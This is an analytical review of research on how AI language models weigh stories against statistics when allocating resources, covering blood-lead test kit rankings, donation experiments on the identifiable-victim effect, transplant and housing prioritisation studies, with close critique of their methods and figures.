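Northfield and Southgate are invented, but Afane and colleagues gave AI systems nearly the same task with real places. They ranked 136 neighbourhoods in Chicago, New York City and Washington, D.C. by their need for children's blood lead tests. They asked commercial systems to distribute 1,000 test kits in each city and compared the answers with their own ranking. The study gives good evidence that the systems' answers were unreliable, but very little evidence that stories were the reason.

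### The task and the answers

Afane and colleagues tested five configurations: ChatGPT 5 in Deep Research and Agent modes, Claude 4.5 in Deep Research and Extended Thinking modes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Deep Research mode. They gave each one the same prompt, changing only the name of the city, and asked it to rank neighbourhoods by four criteria: the number of untested children, the history of lead exposure, the usual number of elevated results per 1,000 tests, and the percentage of residents with public health coverage (mainly Medicaid, for people on low incomes, and Medicare, for people over 65). In the prompt, they described public coverage as "a strong indicator of community vulnerability". They supplied no figures, so the systems had to find them.

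For each city, the researchers chose three target neighbourhoods with the greatest need. A system's accuracy is the share of these nine targets that appeared in its top three for the right city, in any order and with any number of kits.

| System | Chicago targets found | New York targets found | Washington targets found | Reported accuracy | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Deep Research | Austin, Englewood | Borough Park | 20011, 20020, 20002 | 0.66 | 19.6 |
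| ChatGPT 5 Agent | Austin, Englewood | Greenpoint | 20011, 20020 | 0.55 | 23.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Deep Research | Austin | Greenpoint, Borough Park | none | 0.33 | 11.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Extended Thinking | Austin, Englewood | Bedford-Stuyvesant | 20011, 20020 | 0.55 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Deep Research | Englewood | none | 20002 | 0.22 | 3.1 |

ChatGPT 5 Deep Research found two targets in Chicago, one in New York and three in Washington, for a total of 6 out of 9 (0.667). (The paper truncates decimals instead of rounding them.) Each neighbourhood adds 0.11 to the score, so the best system beat the joint runners-up by one neighbourhood. The paper gives only one ranking per system and city, so a second run could easily have changed the order.

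Together the systems found 21 of a possible 45 targets, which is poor but far better than guessing. If the 136 neighbourhoods are Chicago's 77 community areas, New York's 42 health districts and 17 Washington ZIP codes, a system choosing at random would find fewer than one of the nine targets on average.

West Englewood had the second-highest priority score in Chicago, but all five systems left it out of their top three. In New York, ChatGPT 5 Deep Research allocated 120 kits to Hunts Point–Mott Haven in the South Bronx, Gemini allocated 95 and Claude 4.5 Deep Research allocated 90, for a total of 305. Claude 4.5 Extended Thinking allocated another 80 to "Mott Haven". Afane and colleagues report that lead prevalence there is very low compared with that in the target areas.

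In an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Optimizing the Distribution of Blood Lead Level Testing for Children* (2025), two of the same researchers, Afane and Chen, report that in 2021, 3,760 tests in Greenpoint found 97 children with elevated lead, while 3,720 tests in South Beach found 12. If untested children in Greenpoint have elevated lead at the same rate as tested ones, the 120 kits that ChatGPT allocated to Hunts Point would have found about three affected children in Greenpoint.

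The disagreement between systems is worrying whether or not the target list is right. In Washington, Claude 4.5 Deep Research chose ZIP codes 20032, 20019 and 20010, while Claude 4.5 Extended Thinking chose 20011, 20020 and 20032. A health department that switched modes without changing its request would have sent most of these kits to different children. Longer research did not reliably find more targets. Extended Thinking found as many in under three minutes as ChatGPT's Agent mode did in 23.

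In several places, Afane and colleagues describe these results more harshly than their table supports. They write that Englewood appeared in a few outputs and typically ranked fourth to sixth, but four of the five systems put it in their top three, and Gemini gave it the joint largest allocation in Chicago. They write that ChatGPT 5 Deep Research gave 20011 a reduced allocation, but its 180 kits were the joint largest in Washington. They also criticise the choice of South Lawndale, which they had earlier named among Chicago's critical areas for intervention. The accuracy figures do follow from the table. But these slips are a reason for caution about the paper's descriptions of the systems' behaviour that are given without data, including its description of how stories influenced them.

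### The score behind the targets

The target list depends on a priority score with three parts:

priority score = α × P + β × U + γ × H

P is the prevalence of elevated blood lead, U is the percentage of untested children, and H is the share of residents with public health coverage. The Greek letters are weights. The researchers set α to 0.5 and derive the other two from r, the correlation between public coverage and lead prevalence, which was 0.63 in Chicago, 0.46 in New York and 0.41 in Washington.

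The paper contains two different rules for doing this. With r = 0.6, the example used in the text, the first rule gives

γ = 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.30

β = (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.30) = 0.35

The algorithm printed beside the text sets γ equal to the correlation itself:

γ = 0.60

β = (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.60) = 0.20

Neither set of weights adds up to 1. The researchers may have meant 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which do. The difference between the two sets matters because the rule in the text makes prevalence the most important factor, as the researchers say they intended, while the algorithm gives more weight to insurance.

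Suppose two neighbourhoods, Millside and Parkhill, have the same prevalence, and we put every measure on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Prevalence | Untested | Public coverage | Score by the text | Score by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millside | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Parkhill | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

The text ranks Millside first, but the algorithm ranks Parkhill first. The published table lists scores and insurance coverage for the top neighbourhoods but omits their prevalence and untested share, so a reader cannot work out which rule produced the targets.

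The researchers are also inconsistent about the units of prevalence. They define it as cases per 1,000 tests, but for Chicago they describe a value of "4 or more" as a proportion of the children tested. If that means 4%, it is 40 per 1,000. The formula adds prevalence to percentages, so a tenfold change in the scale of prevalence could reorder the list. The paper does not explain how the researchers put the three measures on a common scale.

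Public coverage also may not belong in the score. The main reason to include it is that it correlates with lead prevalence, but the score already includes prevalence, so adding coverage risks counting the same thing twice. Afane and colleagues could reply that coverage also indicates poor access to care, and that it helps where few children have been tested. But those are arguments for a policy, and other researchers might choose differently. Afane and Chen themselves chose differently in their earlier paper. They proposed moving New York's tests towards neighbourhoods with a larger share of recent cases, without using insurance, and estimated that this would find 14% more affected children with the same number of tests.

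The researchers told the systems which four criteria to use but not how much each should count, then scored them against a formula that used these weights. They also asked for the *number* of untested children, whereas the formula uses the *percentage*. A large neighbourhood can rank high on the number and low on the percentage.

### Washington by other measures

This mismatch makes a visible difference in Washington. The DC Department of Energy and Environment's *Childhood Lead Screening Report Fiscal Year 2024* (2026) lists tests, confirmed cases and the estimated number of children under six for each ZIP code. The untested columns below show that estimate minus the number of children tested. They count children who had no test that year, many of whom had been tested earlier.

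| ZIP code | Target in the study? | Confirmed cases | Cases per 1,000 children tested | Children not tested that year | Share not tested | Systems that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20011 | yes | 25 | 12.7 | 7,443 | 79.1% | 3 |
| 20002 | yes | 15 | 12.3 | 6,776 | 84.7% | 2 |
| 20020 | yes | 14 | 11.1 | 5,402 | 81.1% | 3 |
| 20019 | no | 16 | 12.2 | 5,960 | 81.9% | 3 |
| 20032 | no | 5 | 5.6 | 3,938 | 81.6% | 3 |

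Of the five ZIP codes, 20011 had the largest number of untested children but the lowest percentage. ZIP code 20019, which counts as a mistake in the study, had more cases and a higher rate than 20020, as well as a larger number and percentage of untested children.

The newer table raises doubt about one of Afane and colleagues' main examples, though it cannot prove that their targets were wrong at the time, because they used figures from fiscal year 2022. They report that ZIP code 20011 had almost twice the lead prevalence of the next highest area, and criticise systems for ranking it too low. In the 2024 figures, 20011 had over one and a half times as many cases as any other ZIP code, but its rate was barely above that of 20002, and a few areas with small numbers of tests had higher rates. Either the rates changed a great deal in two years, or the earlier comparison was closer to a count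 of cases. A count favours populous areas, which is the bias that Afane and colleagues attribute to the AI systems in Washington.

During fiscal year 2024, the department ran an advertising campaign to get children tested, aimed at these five ZIP codes. Of the 15 choices the AI systems made in Washington, 14 were on the department's list, but only eight matched the study's targets. The one choice not on the department's list was 20010, from Claude 4.5 Deep Research.

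The department's list isn't necessarily correct, though. ZIP code 20032 had a much lower rate of elevated lead than the others, and Gemini's allocation of 255 kits there looks hard to defend on that ground. But over 40% of its residents have public coverage, which the researchers had told the systems was a strong sign of vulnerability. A system could have chosen 20032 by weighting that criterion heavily, without reading any stories about the place.

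### How a system could end up in the South Bronx

Hunts Point is the study's most likely example of narrative overriding measurement. The South Bronx has drawn decades of reporting on poverty, asthma and truck traffic, and a model trained on enough of it might well rate lead as worst there too. All three of Gemini's New York choices were in the South Bronx.

Official publications could also have led the model to the South Bronx. The New York City Department of Health and Mental Hygiene's *Progress in Preventing Elevated Blood Lead Levels in New York City* (2022) has a heading stating that the burden of lead exposure is highest among children of colour and children in high-poverty neighbourhoods. But the figures under the heading show a slightly higher rate of elevated results in moderate-poverty areas (12.0 per 1,000 children tested) than in high-poverty areas (11.2). The rate in the wealthiest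 areas was 7.4. A model that relied on the heading and then looked for the city's poorest districts would choose the South Bronx. It would have misread the evidence, but it would be relying on a health department's summary of test results, not an anecdote. The prompt's emphasis on public health coverage would push it towards the same choice.

Another of the New York errors may be partly due to confusion over names. ChatGPT 5 Deep Research sent 135 kits to Williamsburg–Bushwick, which counts as a miss, and left out Greenpoint, which is a target. Bklyner, a Brooklyn news site, explained in an article on 2018 test results that the area labelled Greenpoint in the data included much of Williamsburg, then reported that Williamsburg had the highest rate in the city. A system that read such an article could have identified the right area but sent the kits to the district with the more familiar name.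 Counting that choice as correct would raise the system's accuracy from 6 to 7 out of 9. If this explanation is right, a news article led the system towards the indicator, but its wording also caused the mistake about boundaries.

The other fault that Afane and colleagues report is old data, some of which may have been hard to avoid. When Afane and Chen wrote their earlier paper, the public figures for New York's neighbourhoods stopped at 2021. Newer citywide figures were not directly comparable with the older ones because the city had lowered the blood lead level that it counts as elevated. In 2021 it reported 10.8 children per 1,000 at or above 5 micrograms per decilitre. Its report on 2023 gives 21.7 per 1,000 at or above 3.5 micrograms. A system that compared the two rates directly might wrongly report that lead poisoning had doubled.

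### What the evidence says about stories

Afane and colleagues write that the systems relied on "articles discussing neighborhood vulnerability without empirical support", and that these articles influenced the rankings. They had the systems' full reports, and there is no reason to doubt that such articles appeared in them. Many web pages about poor neighbourhoods contain no test results.

The paper gives too little evidence that the articles the systems cited influenced their rankings. The researchers do not identify any of the articles, count how often the systems cited them, or quote a passage in which a system moves a neighbourhood up the list because of one. They also did not run a comparison without the articles or make sure that the systems had the numbers, for example by putting a table in the prompt. A system that cited an article about Hunts Point may therefore have found no better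 evidence.

The system could have left out West Englewood for several reasons, all of which would produce the same top three. It may not have found the neighbourhood's figures, or may have found old ones. It may have treated Englewood and West Englewood as one place. It may also have followed the prompt, where the number of untested children came first. In their notes on Chicago's top neighbourhoods, Afane and colleagues mention large numbers of untested children in Englewood and Austin, but only high prevalence and high public coverage in West Englewood. Or the system may have read a moving article about North Lawndale.

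The study directly supports only one of the four ways of arriving at Southgate, the misuse of data, because the researchers report outdated figures. They do not say how many there were or show that newer figures would have changed a ranking. Missing data is also possible, because the systems had to search for everything. A different weighting of the criteria probably explains some of the misses, especially in Washington. The study does not establish that any override occurred, but it does not rule overrides out.

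### Newer models

All three companies have since replaced the models in the study. Afane and colleagues recommended repeating the test as new versions came out, but nobody appears to have published a repeat. Much of the task is finding the figures, so better search could make a large difference, and the 2025 scores are a poor guide to how accurate a current system would be.

The nearest follow-up, *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), cites the lead study among earlier work on models as planners, but asks models to judge their own share of a resource. Each model plays one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, is told what the items are worth to it, and decides whether to accept its share or swap with another pirate. The paper compares the answers with those of 150 people who faced the same divisions. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model tested, agreed with the matching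 person 61% of the time, while Phi-4, a much smaller and older model, agreed 67% of the time.

The prompt in the pirate case includes all the relevant values, so failed searches cannot explain the disagreement. Agreement with ordinary people is a different standard from agreement with a health researcher's formula. But the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will weigh competing criteria as its users would. A health department that wants untested children to count for more than insurance coverage still has to tell the model so.

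## Controlled experiments: donations to one named victim or to many

Afane and colleagues let the AI systems find their own evidence, so they could not separate the effect of a story from the effect of a missing table. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving the model all the information in one message and changing only the description of the people in need.

In *Narrative over Numbers*, the computer scientist Syed Rifat Raiyan ran ten experiments of this kind on 16 models in March and April 2026 and collected 51,955 usable answers. On average, the models gave slightly more to a named child than to millions of people described by statistics. But the results differed sharply between models, and the large number of answers makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

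### The five-dollar task

The prompt describes a situation in which the model has earned $5 for completing a survey and can donate any part of it to Save the Children. It then presents either Rokia's story or the famine statistics, both taken from Small and colleagues' experiment. The model must choose a whole number of dollars from 0 to 5, rate how upsetting and touching it found the situation, and briefly explain its choice. The answer format puts the amount first and the explanation last, so a model that doesn't reason before answering chooses the amount before it writes any justification.

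Raiyan varied the wording to avoid depending on a single text. Four other children, such as nine-year-old Moussa from Niger, sometimes took Rokia's place, and the statistics came in five versions. This partly addresses the worry that models have memorised Rokia's case and the expected result. But the rest of Rokia's paragraph appears to stay the same when another child replaces her, and Raiyan does not report whether the other children received as much as she did.

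The first experiment also varied the model's role and the question. Some prompts assigned no role, and others assigned the role of a study participant or an adviser to a donor. The question was how much the model would give, how much a typical person should give, or how much the model would advise someone else to give.

Neither description shows who needs the money more or what $5 would achieve, and the prompt contains no rule for weighing one kind of need against another. A story therefore cannot override the indicators here by changing a decision they support. Each prompt contains only one of the two descriptions, so a model that gives Rokia $5 and the millions $4 hasn't chosen between them. It is sensitive to the description, but that isn't necessarily an error.

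### What the models gave

Donations averaged $4.06 for named children and $3.79 for victims described by statistics. The 27-cent difference corresponds to an effect size (d) of 0.223, about twice the average in Lee and Feeley's review of human experiments. Later work has revised that average towards zero.

The table gives the averages for each model. Its last two columns separate the results by temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. At temperature 0, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word.

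| Model | Named child | Statistics | d | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | undefined |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Qwen3-235B | $4.29 | $3.40 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
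| LLaMA 3 70B Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 | not reported | 0.41 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | $5.00 | $4.90 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA 3 8B Instruct | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $3.15 | $3.30 | −0.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
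| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| LLaMA 3 8B Base | $1.40 | $3.00 | −0.70 | 0.34 | not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

According to Raiyan's tests, the first eight models significantly favoured the named child, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 significantly favoured the many, and the other six showed no significant preference either way.

Two of those six, Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA 3 8B Instruct, gave the maximum of $5 every time. They might have given Rokia more if the limit had been higher, so their d of zero doesn't show that they treat the two descriptions alike. The limit also distorts d for other models. Because d divides the gap by the variation in a model's answers, and Granite's answers hardly vary, Granite's gap of 10 cents gives a d of 0.30, while Grok's gap of 40 cents gives only 0.40. For a health department, the gap in dollars is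 more useful than d.

Some of the most striking results depend on the sampling temperature. GPT-OSS-120B slightly favoured the statistics at 0 and strongly favoured the named child at 0.7. GPT-5.2 did the reverse. Raiyan suggests that competing training goals may explain GPT-5.2's reversal, and that GPT-OSS-120B's most likely answer is balanced but random sampling brings out a strong preference for the named child. A single d for either model therefore combines opposite preferences at the two temperatures. Kimi K2.5, which has the largest d, supplied only 35 usable answers, compared with 130 from most other models.

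The headline average also does not seem to come from the whole experiment. Raiyan presents it as the result of 3,726 trials, but the separate figures for the two temperatures cover all of those trials, and named children averaged no more than $3.62 at either temperature. Combining the figures for both temperatures gives a gap of about 17 cents and a d of about 0.13. The results for individual models, and apparently the headline average, use only about half of the trials, and Raiyan does not explain the selection.

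The repeated runs add less information than they seem to. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5.2 gave 50 answers about a named child, averaging exactly $3.00, and 50 about the statistics, averaging exactly $4.00. Five answers to each description, each counted ten times, reproduce those averages and the published d to three decimal places. For example, all five answers about the named child might have been $3, and those about the statistics $3, $3, $4, $5 and $5. The other models' averages at this temperature fit the same pattern. Nearly all are multiples of 20 cents, although an average of 50 whole-dollar answers could be any multiple of two cents. Most likely, each model gave the same answer whenever it saw the same prompt. With only five answers per description, even GPT-5.2's one-dollar gap just misses statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

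We can estimate whether models in general favour a named victim by counting each model as one observation. The 16 values of d average 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.79. Without LLaMA 3 8B Base, which often failed to follow the answer format, the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.86. Models therefore probably favour the named child on average, but the effect may be tiny, and the average is a poor predictor of what any particular model will do. Nobody appears to have repeated the donation task on models released since April 2026.

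### Whether reasoning reverses the effect

Raiyan concludes that models specialised in reasoning reverse the effect. If so, an agency could choose a reasoning model and worry less about the influence of stories. The evidence comes from GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and, less clearly, Claude Opus 4.6. Raiyan labels only DeepSeek-R1 as a reasoning model in the list of 16 models, and DeepSeek-R1's two averages were identical at a temperature of 0.

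Several of the models that most favoured the named child can also reason. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B as a reasoning model, Kimi K2.5 has a thinking mode, and *Value Leakage* (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning set to high. Conversely, GPT-5.2 can run with reasoning switched off, and Raiyan does not report which setting the experiment used, so the claim may rest partly on a model that wasn't reasoning.

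A better test compares the same model with reasoning on and off. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, made this comparison with five families of models, including GPT-5.2. The models had to choose which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. The researchers then added a short text favouring one group. With reasoning on, models were less affected by an emotional appeal ("It would make me really happy if you favored" one group) and more affected by three examples in which someone had chosen the smaller group. But the emotional appeal concerned the user's wishes, and a story about a victim might have a different effect.

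Blandfort and colleagues also found that when GPT-5.2 ran without reasoning and an added text detectably affected its choice of whom to save, the effect went against the text's intended direction 75% of the time. This might explain GPT-5.2's unusual result, since a model that tends to choose against appeals could give less to Rokia without calculating how to help the most people.

### Answering as a person would

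In all of Raiyan's experiments after the first, the prompt told the model it was a participant in a behavioural economics study and should answer "naturally and honestly as a person would". A model that gives Rokia more under this instruction may be predicting what people do. If it relies on the many textbooks and papers that describe the identifiable victim effect as well established, it will predict a larger effect than recent experiments on people have found.

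Assigned roles can greatly change a model's generosity. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models to divide money with another player. The models gave away 49.1% on average when the prompt described them as generous, and 22.1% when it described them as selfish.

The first donation experiment included prompts with no role and prompts with the adviser's role, so it could have shown how much the role matters, but Raiyan did not publish separate results for them. An agency would want those results most, because it would not ask a model to imitate a volunteer in a psychology study when ranking real cases.

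The role is a particular problem in Experiment 3, which tested whether the effect persists when the model is first given different explanations of it. Before the donation question, the model read one of three short texts. The first said that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics, and the second said that people react less strongly to statistics than to individuals. The third called this tendency irrational and told the model to be consistent and put resources where they do the most good. The named child kept an advantage after all three texts (d = 0.35, 0.30 and 0.27), and the differences between these values could easily be due to chance.

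Raiyan takes this to mean the effect is robust. But a model that has just read that people favour individuals, and is told to answer as a person would, follows its instructions by favouring the individual. The third text is a fairer test because it asks for the opposite. Even so, the model saw only one description, so to be consistent it would have had to imagine how much it would have given in the other version of the experiment.

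### One child, eight children and three million

Experiment 7 varied the number of hungry children from one child to three million. The average gift fell from $3.29 to $2.38, a drop of 28%. The number of children accounted for a third of the variation in LLaMA 3 70B's answers, but none of the variation in Granite's or Qwen's.

Raiyan argues that a rational donor should give more as the number of victims rises, ideally in proportion. Proportional giving is impossible under a $5 limit, since a donor who gave $5 to three million children would have to give 17 cents to 100,000 and almost nothing to one. It is also not obvious that the gift should rise at all, because a donor could reasonably give the same amount to a large famine as to a small one if $5 buys the same number of meals in both.

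Giving less as the number of children rises is harder to defend, but the number may not be the only cause of the drop. In the example Raiyan prints, the single child is Amara, aged six, while the 100,000 children have no names or ages. Part of the drop could therefore come from losing the name. A model may also treat $5 as making no visible difference to three million people, as some human donors do.

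Experiment 8 varied the number of victims and the amount of detail separately, using the design Kogut and Ritov had tried on Israeli students. The victims were one child or eight children at a medical centre, in danger of dying from malnutrition and a treatable illness. The barest version gave the model no other information about them. The fullest version included a short biography of each child. For example, Rokia wore her hair in two small braids, and Boubacar was known for making everyone smile.

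| | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No personal details | $3.33 | $3.13 |
| Full story | $3.598 | $3.594 |

Stories raised the average gift to one child by about 26 cents and the average gift to eight children by about 46 cents. This is the opposite of the human result that the experiment set out to copy, in which identifying the children raised gifts only for the single child. An organisation worried that stories favour one person over a group might try telling the group's stories as well, although eight biographies would lengthen the prompt.

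Raiyan calls the near-identical gifts in the bottom row "perfect quantity neglect" and writes that the narratives overrode the models' sensitivity to numbers. The top row contradicts the second claim. Without stories, the models gave less to eight children than to one, so they had no tendency to favour the larger group that the stories could have overridden.

The first claim depends on the cost of treatment. In Kogut and Ritov's version, the same sum would save either the one child or all eight, which made the group much better value. Raiyan's prompts give no price and describe the children only as needing "adequate funding", so readers can't tell whether the group is better value. If treating eight children costs eight times as much as treating one, a dollar does the same good either way, and equal gifts are sensible.

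### Names, details and distance

Experiment 9 tested whether each identifying detail about a victim raises the amount models give. The description grew in six steps, from a bare "child" in need through age, gender, name and home town to a full story. Adding age raised the average gift by 38 cents, the largest increase of any step. Adding gender, name and home town then lowered it to $3.27, and the full story raised it to $3.62.

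Raiyan calls the dip "demographic detail fatigue" and suggests that a list of attributes makes the victim look like a record in a database. This explanation is a guess. It is more certain that a name alone does not produce the effect, since gifts fell when the anonymous seven-year-old girl was given the name Rokia.

The details that raised donations may have done so by conveying need. A seven-year-old is more vulnerable than a person of unknown age, as Raiyan acknowledges. In the printed version of Rokia's full story, she likes playing with her younger brother, but she also weighs only 28 pounds and may die. A doctor who ignored the braids and the brother would still act on the weight. To test whether the biography itself affects donations, an experimenter would have to include the medical facts in every version.

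The same problem affects the study's largest gap between named and statistical victims. In Experiment 10, the named child lived in Appalachia, Moldova or Mali, and the corresponding statistics described poverty and untreated illness in the same region. Naming the child had an effect of d = 1.26 in Appalachia, 1.14 in Moldova and 0.99 in Mali, about five times the headline figure. The prompt said the money would help with "the medical treatment described below". The Appalachian text describes Emily, a girl at a county hospital whose life is in danger because her family can't pay. The statistical text gives child poverty rates and the number of untreated children, but mentions no programme the money could support and nobody about to die. A donor could therefore prefer Emily only because there was a treatment to pay for.

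Distance had a much smaller effect. Emily received an average of $4.08 and Rokia $3.80, while the statistical appeals received between $2.80 and $2.88 in every region. Raiyan interprets the 28-cent difference as a bias towards culturally close victims and attributes most of it to GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to the American child and $2.76 to the Malian one. If all 16 models count equally, that model's gap accounts for only about 11 of the 28 cents. This interpretation also assumes that a model counts as American, though the prompt doesn't specify where the donor lives. The preference is also hard to justify by need, because Rokia weighs seven pounds less than Emily and a dollar probably buys more care in Mali.

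### Stories about who is to blame

Donation experiments that compare one named victim with a group of statistical victims vary both whether victims are named and how many there are. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, avoided this by giving the models only requests from named individuals. Lukk asked fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to divide $10,000 among people who needed help with rent, medical bills or education, without asking the models to imitate anyone.

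The requests gave different reasons for the need. In one, a person behind on the rent had been laid off after months of weak sales. In other versions, the person had quit to look for better work or had lost the job after missing shifts because of drinking. Another version of the drinking story added that the person had started treatment and been sober for over 30 days.

These explanations had a large effect on the allocations. An equal split among five people would give each of them $2,000. On average, people whose need had an outside cause received $469 more than people whose need resulted from their own choice, who in turn received $691 more than people whose need had a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Adding treatment or a similar effort at recovery to a request increased the amount by $795. Names had a much smaller effect. When requests differed only in names that suggested race or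 gender, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious, the average gap was $121 between white claimants and other groups and $102 between men and women.

Lukk had no human participants for comparison, but the pattern matches surveys in which people judge the unlucky more deserving than the imprudent. The models may not have made a mistake. They were asked to set priorities without being told whether blame should count, and some of the explanations also help predict what will happen. Rent money may keep someone housed for longer if that person has stopped drinking. That reasoning applies less well to the person who quit a job, who might find another as quickly as someone who was laid off.

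Models do nearly the opposite when allocating kidneys. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, seven of them with reasoning both on and off, on a scenario with two patients who needed the same transplant. Patient B had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking but had stopped, while Patient A had no such history. The scenario equalised the medical effects of the behaviour and kept the patients otherwise identical, so they differed only in their stories.

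In the original human study, 67.6% of participants gave the kidney to Patient A, and most of the rest chose to decide at random. Most model configurations chose to decide at random nearly every time. Reasoning models picked Patient A in 9.4% of cases, and non-reasoning models did so in 24.7%. In related questions, the models held patients with a past like Patient B's about as responsible for their behaviour as people did, but they rated it unfair to allocate a kidney on that basis (5.6 on a seven-point scale, against 3.9 for people). A few models were exceptions, including Llama-4-Scout, which chose Patient A almost every time.

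This result weakens the case for generalising from the donation experiments, because it shows that models can set aside a story that people act on, at least when the story has no bearing on need or benefit. Hosseini and colleagues also told the models to act as study participants, so that role evidently does not force a model to copy people. The role remains a problem for Raiyan's experiments, but it may not explain the whole effect.

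Blame reduced a tenant's share by hundreds of dollars but hardly affected a kidney patient's chances, and the reason is unclear. Models could have split Lukk's money equally and rarely did, so the lack of a neutral option does not explain the difference. Models may have learned medical ethics' strong tradition of equal treatment. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), all 11 models tested put justice ahead of patient benefit, autonomy and avoiding harm when these conflicted. Another possible reason is that the kidney scenario ruled out any medical difference between the patients, whereas Lukk left the models to guess whether the help would last. A third scenario in Hosseini and colleagues' study, about hip replacements, gives this explanation a little support, because smoking complicates recovery. Claude Haiku without reasoning had decided at random in every kidney and lung cancer trial,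 but it gave the hip to the non-smoker 85% of the time. Most models did not change in this way.

Models may also rate a person's character more highly after a story in which something bad happens to that person. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested for the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to see victims as more moral than other people. Liu gave five models a story about Lucia, a student whose classmate borrows her iPad. The classmate returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. Lucia behaves the same way in both, but all five models rated her trustworthiness and moral character higher when the iPad was broken. The increase ranged from 0.5 points on a nine-point scale for DeepSeek V3.1 to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.5 for people in the experiment that Liu adapted.

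Liu averaged ten answers from each model for each version, so the ranking of models is uncertain. In a second story, about an assault, ChatGPT 5 Instant and DeepSeek V3.1 already gave the woman the maximum rating of nine when nothing had happened to her, so their ratings could not rise, as with the $5 donations. The models also only judged character and did not allocate anything. But if a system were told to consider how deserving each applicant is, a burglary described in one file could raise that applicant's rating without changing their need.

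### A sentence set against a stated benefit

Of these experiments, the one closest to a test of override gives the model a measured difference first and a social detail second. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models which of two patients should have priority for treatment. Successful treatment would give either patient about 20 extra years in full health. Person A had an 85% chance of success, and Person B had 82.5% in some versions and 78.75% in others. The expected benefit was therefore 17 years for A and either 16.5 or 15.75 for B. The models were instructed to focus on relevant clinical considerations.

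The model divided its recommendation between A and B as two probabilities. It then received the same case with one added detail, for example that Person B came from a lower-income background and Person A did not. The treatment and its chances of success were the same, so under these instructions the recommendation should not have changed. If the detail raised B's probability above one half, that would come close to an override. However, B's disadvantage was small, and some people would consider another of the eight details, being someone's main caregiver, relevant to a fair allocation.

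The details that changed the recommendations most were a lower-income background, a minority background and being a primary caregiver. The four models broadly agreed on which details mattered more, but not on how much they mattered.

Gibson and colleagues also found that the size of the shift, and often its direction, depended on whether the model's first answer remained in its context. They tested this by asking both questions in one conversation or in two separate requests. The two methods gave detectably different results in 16 of 32 combinations of model and detail. In 11 of those, the conversation moved the model further towards B. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the conversation mostly had the opposite effect.

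One explanation is that repeating a question with one new fact suggests to the model that the user expects the fact to matter. Separate requests remove that hint, so they better measure the effect of the fact itself. But follow-ups like this also occur in real use, such as when a caseworker asks a chatbot about two households and then adds that one of them includes a veteran.

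## Tests on case records: homelessness rankings and emergency triage

Real case files contain much more than the single sentence that separates two patients in an experiment. Pokharel and colleagues gave models questionnaires from people seeking homelessness services in St. Louis. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave them emergency department cases. The models did badly at both tasks, but neither study tested narrative evidence against quantitative evidence, so the failures may have had causes other than how the models weigh the two.

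### Ranking households in St. Louis

The St. Louis files date from 2021 to 2024 and cover 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. Each contains a household's answers to a fixed list of questions, such as where they most often sleep and how long ago they last had stable housing. The files contain no narrative, and their only prose is a few short answers such as "boyfriend's house".

Language models are unreliable at ordering a long list, so the researchers built their rankings from pairs. They showed a model two households' answers and asked which should get transitional housing, a scarce long-term place with support, while the other got an emergency shelter bed. They repeated this for a random 40% of all possible pairs, or about 21,000 comparisons for the single adults. Each household's score is the share of time someone would spend there on a long walk from household to household,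 if they always moved to one that beat the household they were leaving. Households score highest when they beat many others, especially others that often won themselves.

The files were confidential, so the researchers ran the models on their own computers. This limited them to two small models from around 2024, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. They produced two rankings with each. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

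| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first run against second | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, first run against second | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
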